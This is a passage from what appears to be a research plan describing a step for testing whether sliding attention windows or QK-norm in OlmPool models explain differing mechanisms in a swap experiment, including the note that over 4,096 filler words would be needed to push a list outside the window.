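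**Step 4.** If step 3 finds different mechanisms, she repeats that step on OlmPool models with and without windows, and with and without QK-norm. If the swap fails only in the models with windows, across several seeds, windows can cause the change. If the swap works in all the models, the cause is more likely the training data or a design choice that OlmPool doesn't cover, such as Gemma 3's ratio of local to global layers. OlmPool's windows follow OLMo 3, so she would need more than 4,096 filler words to put the first list outside the window.
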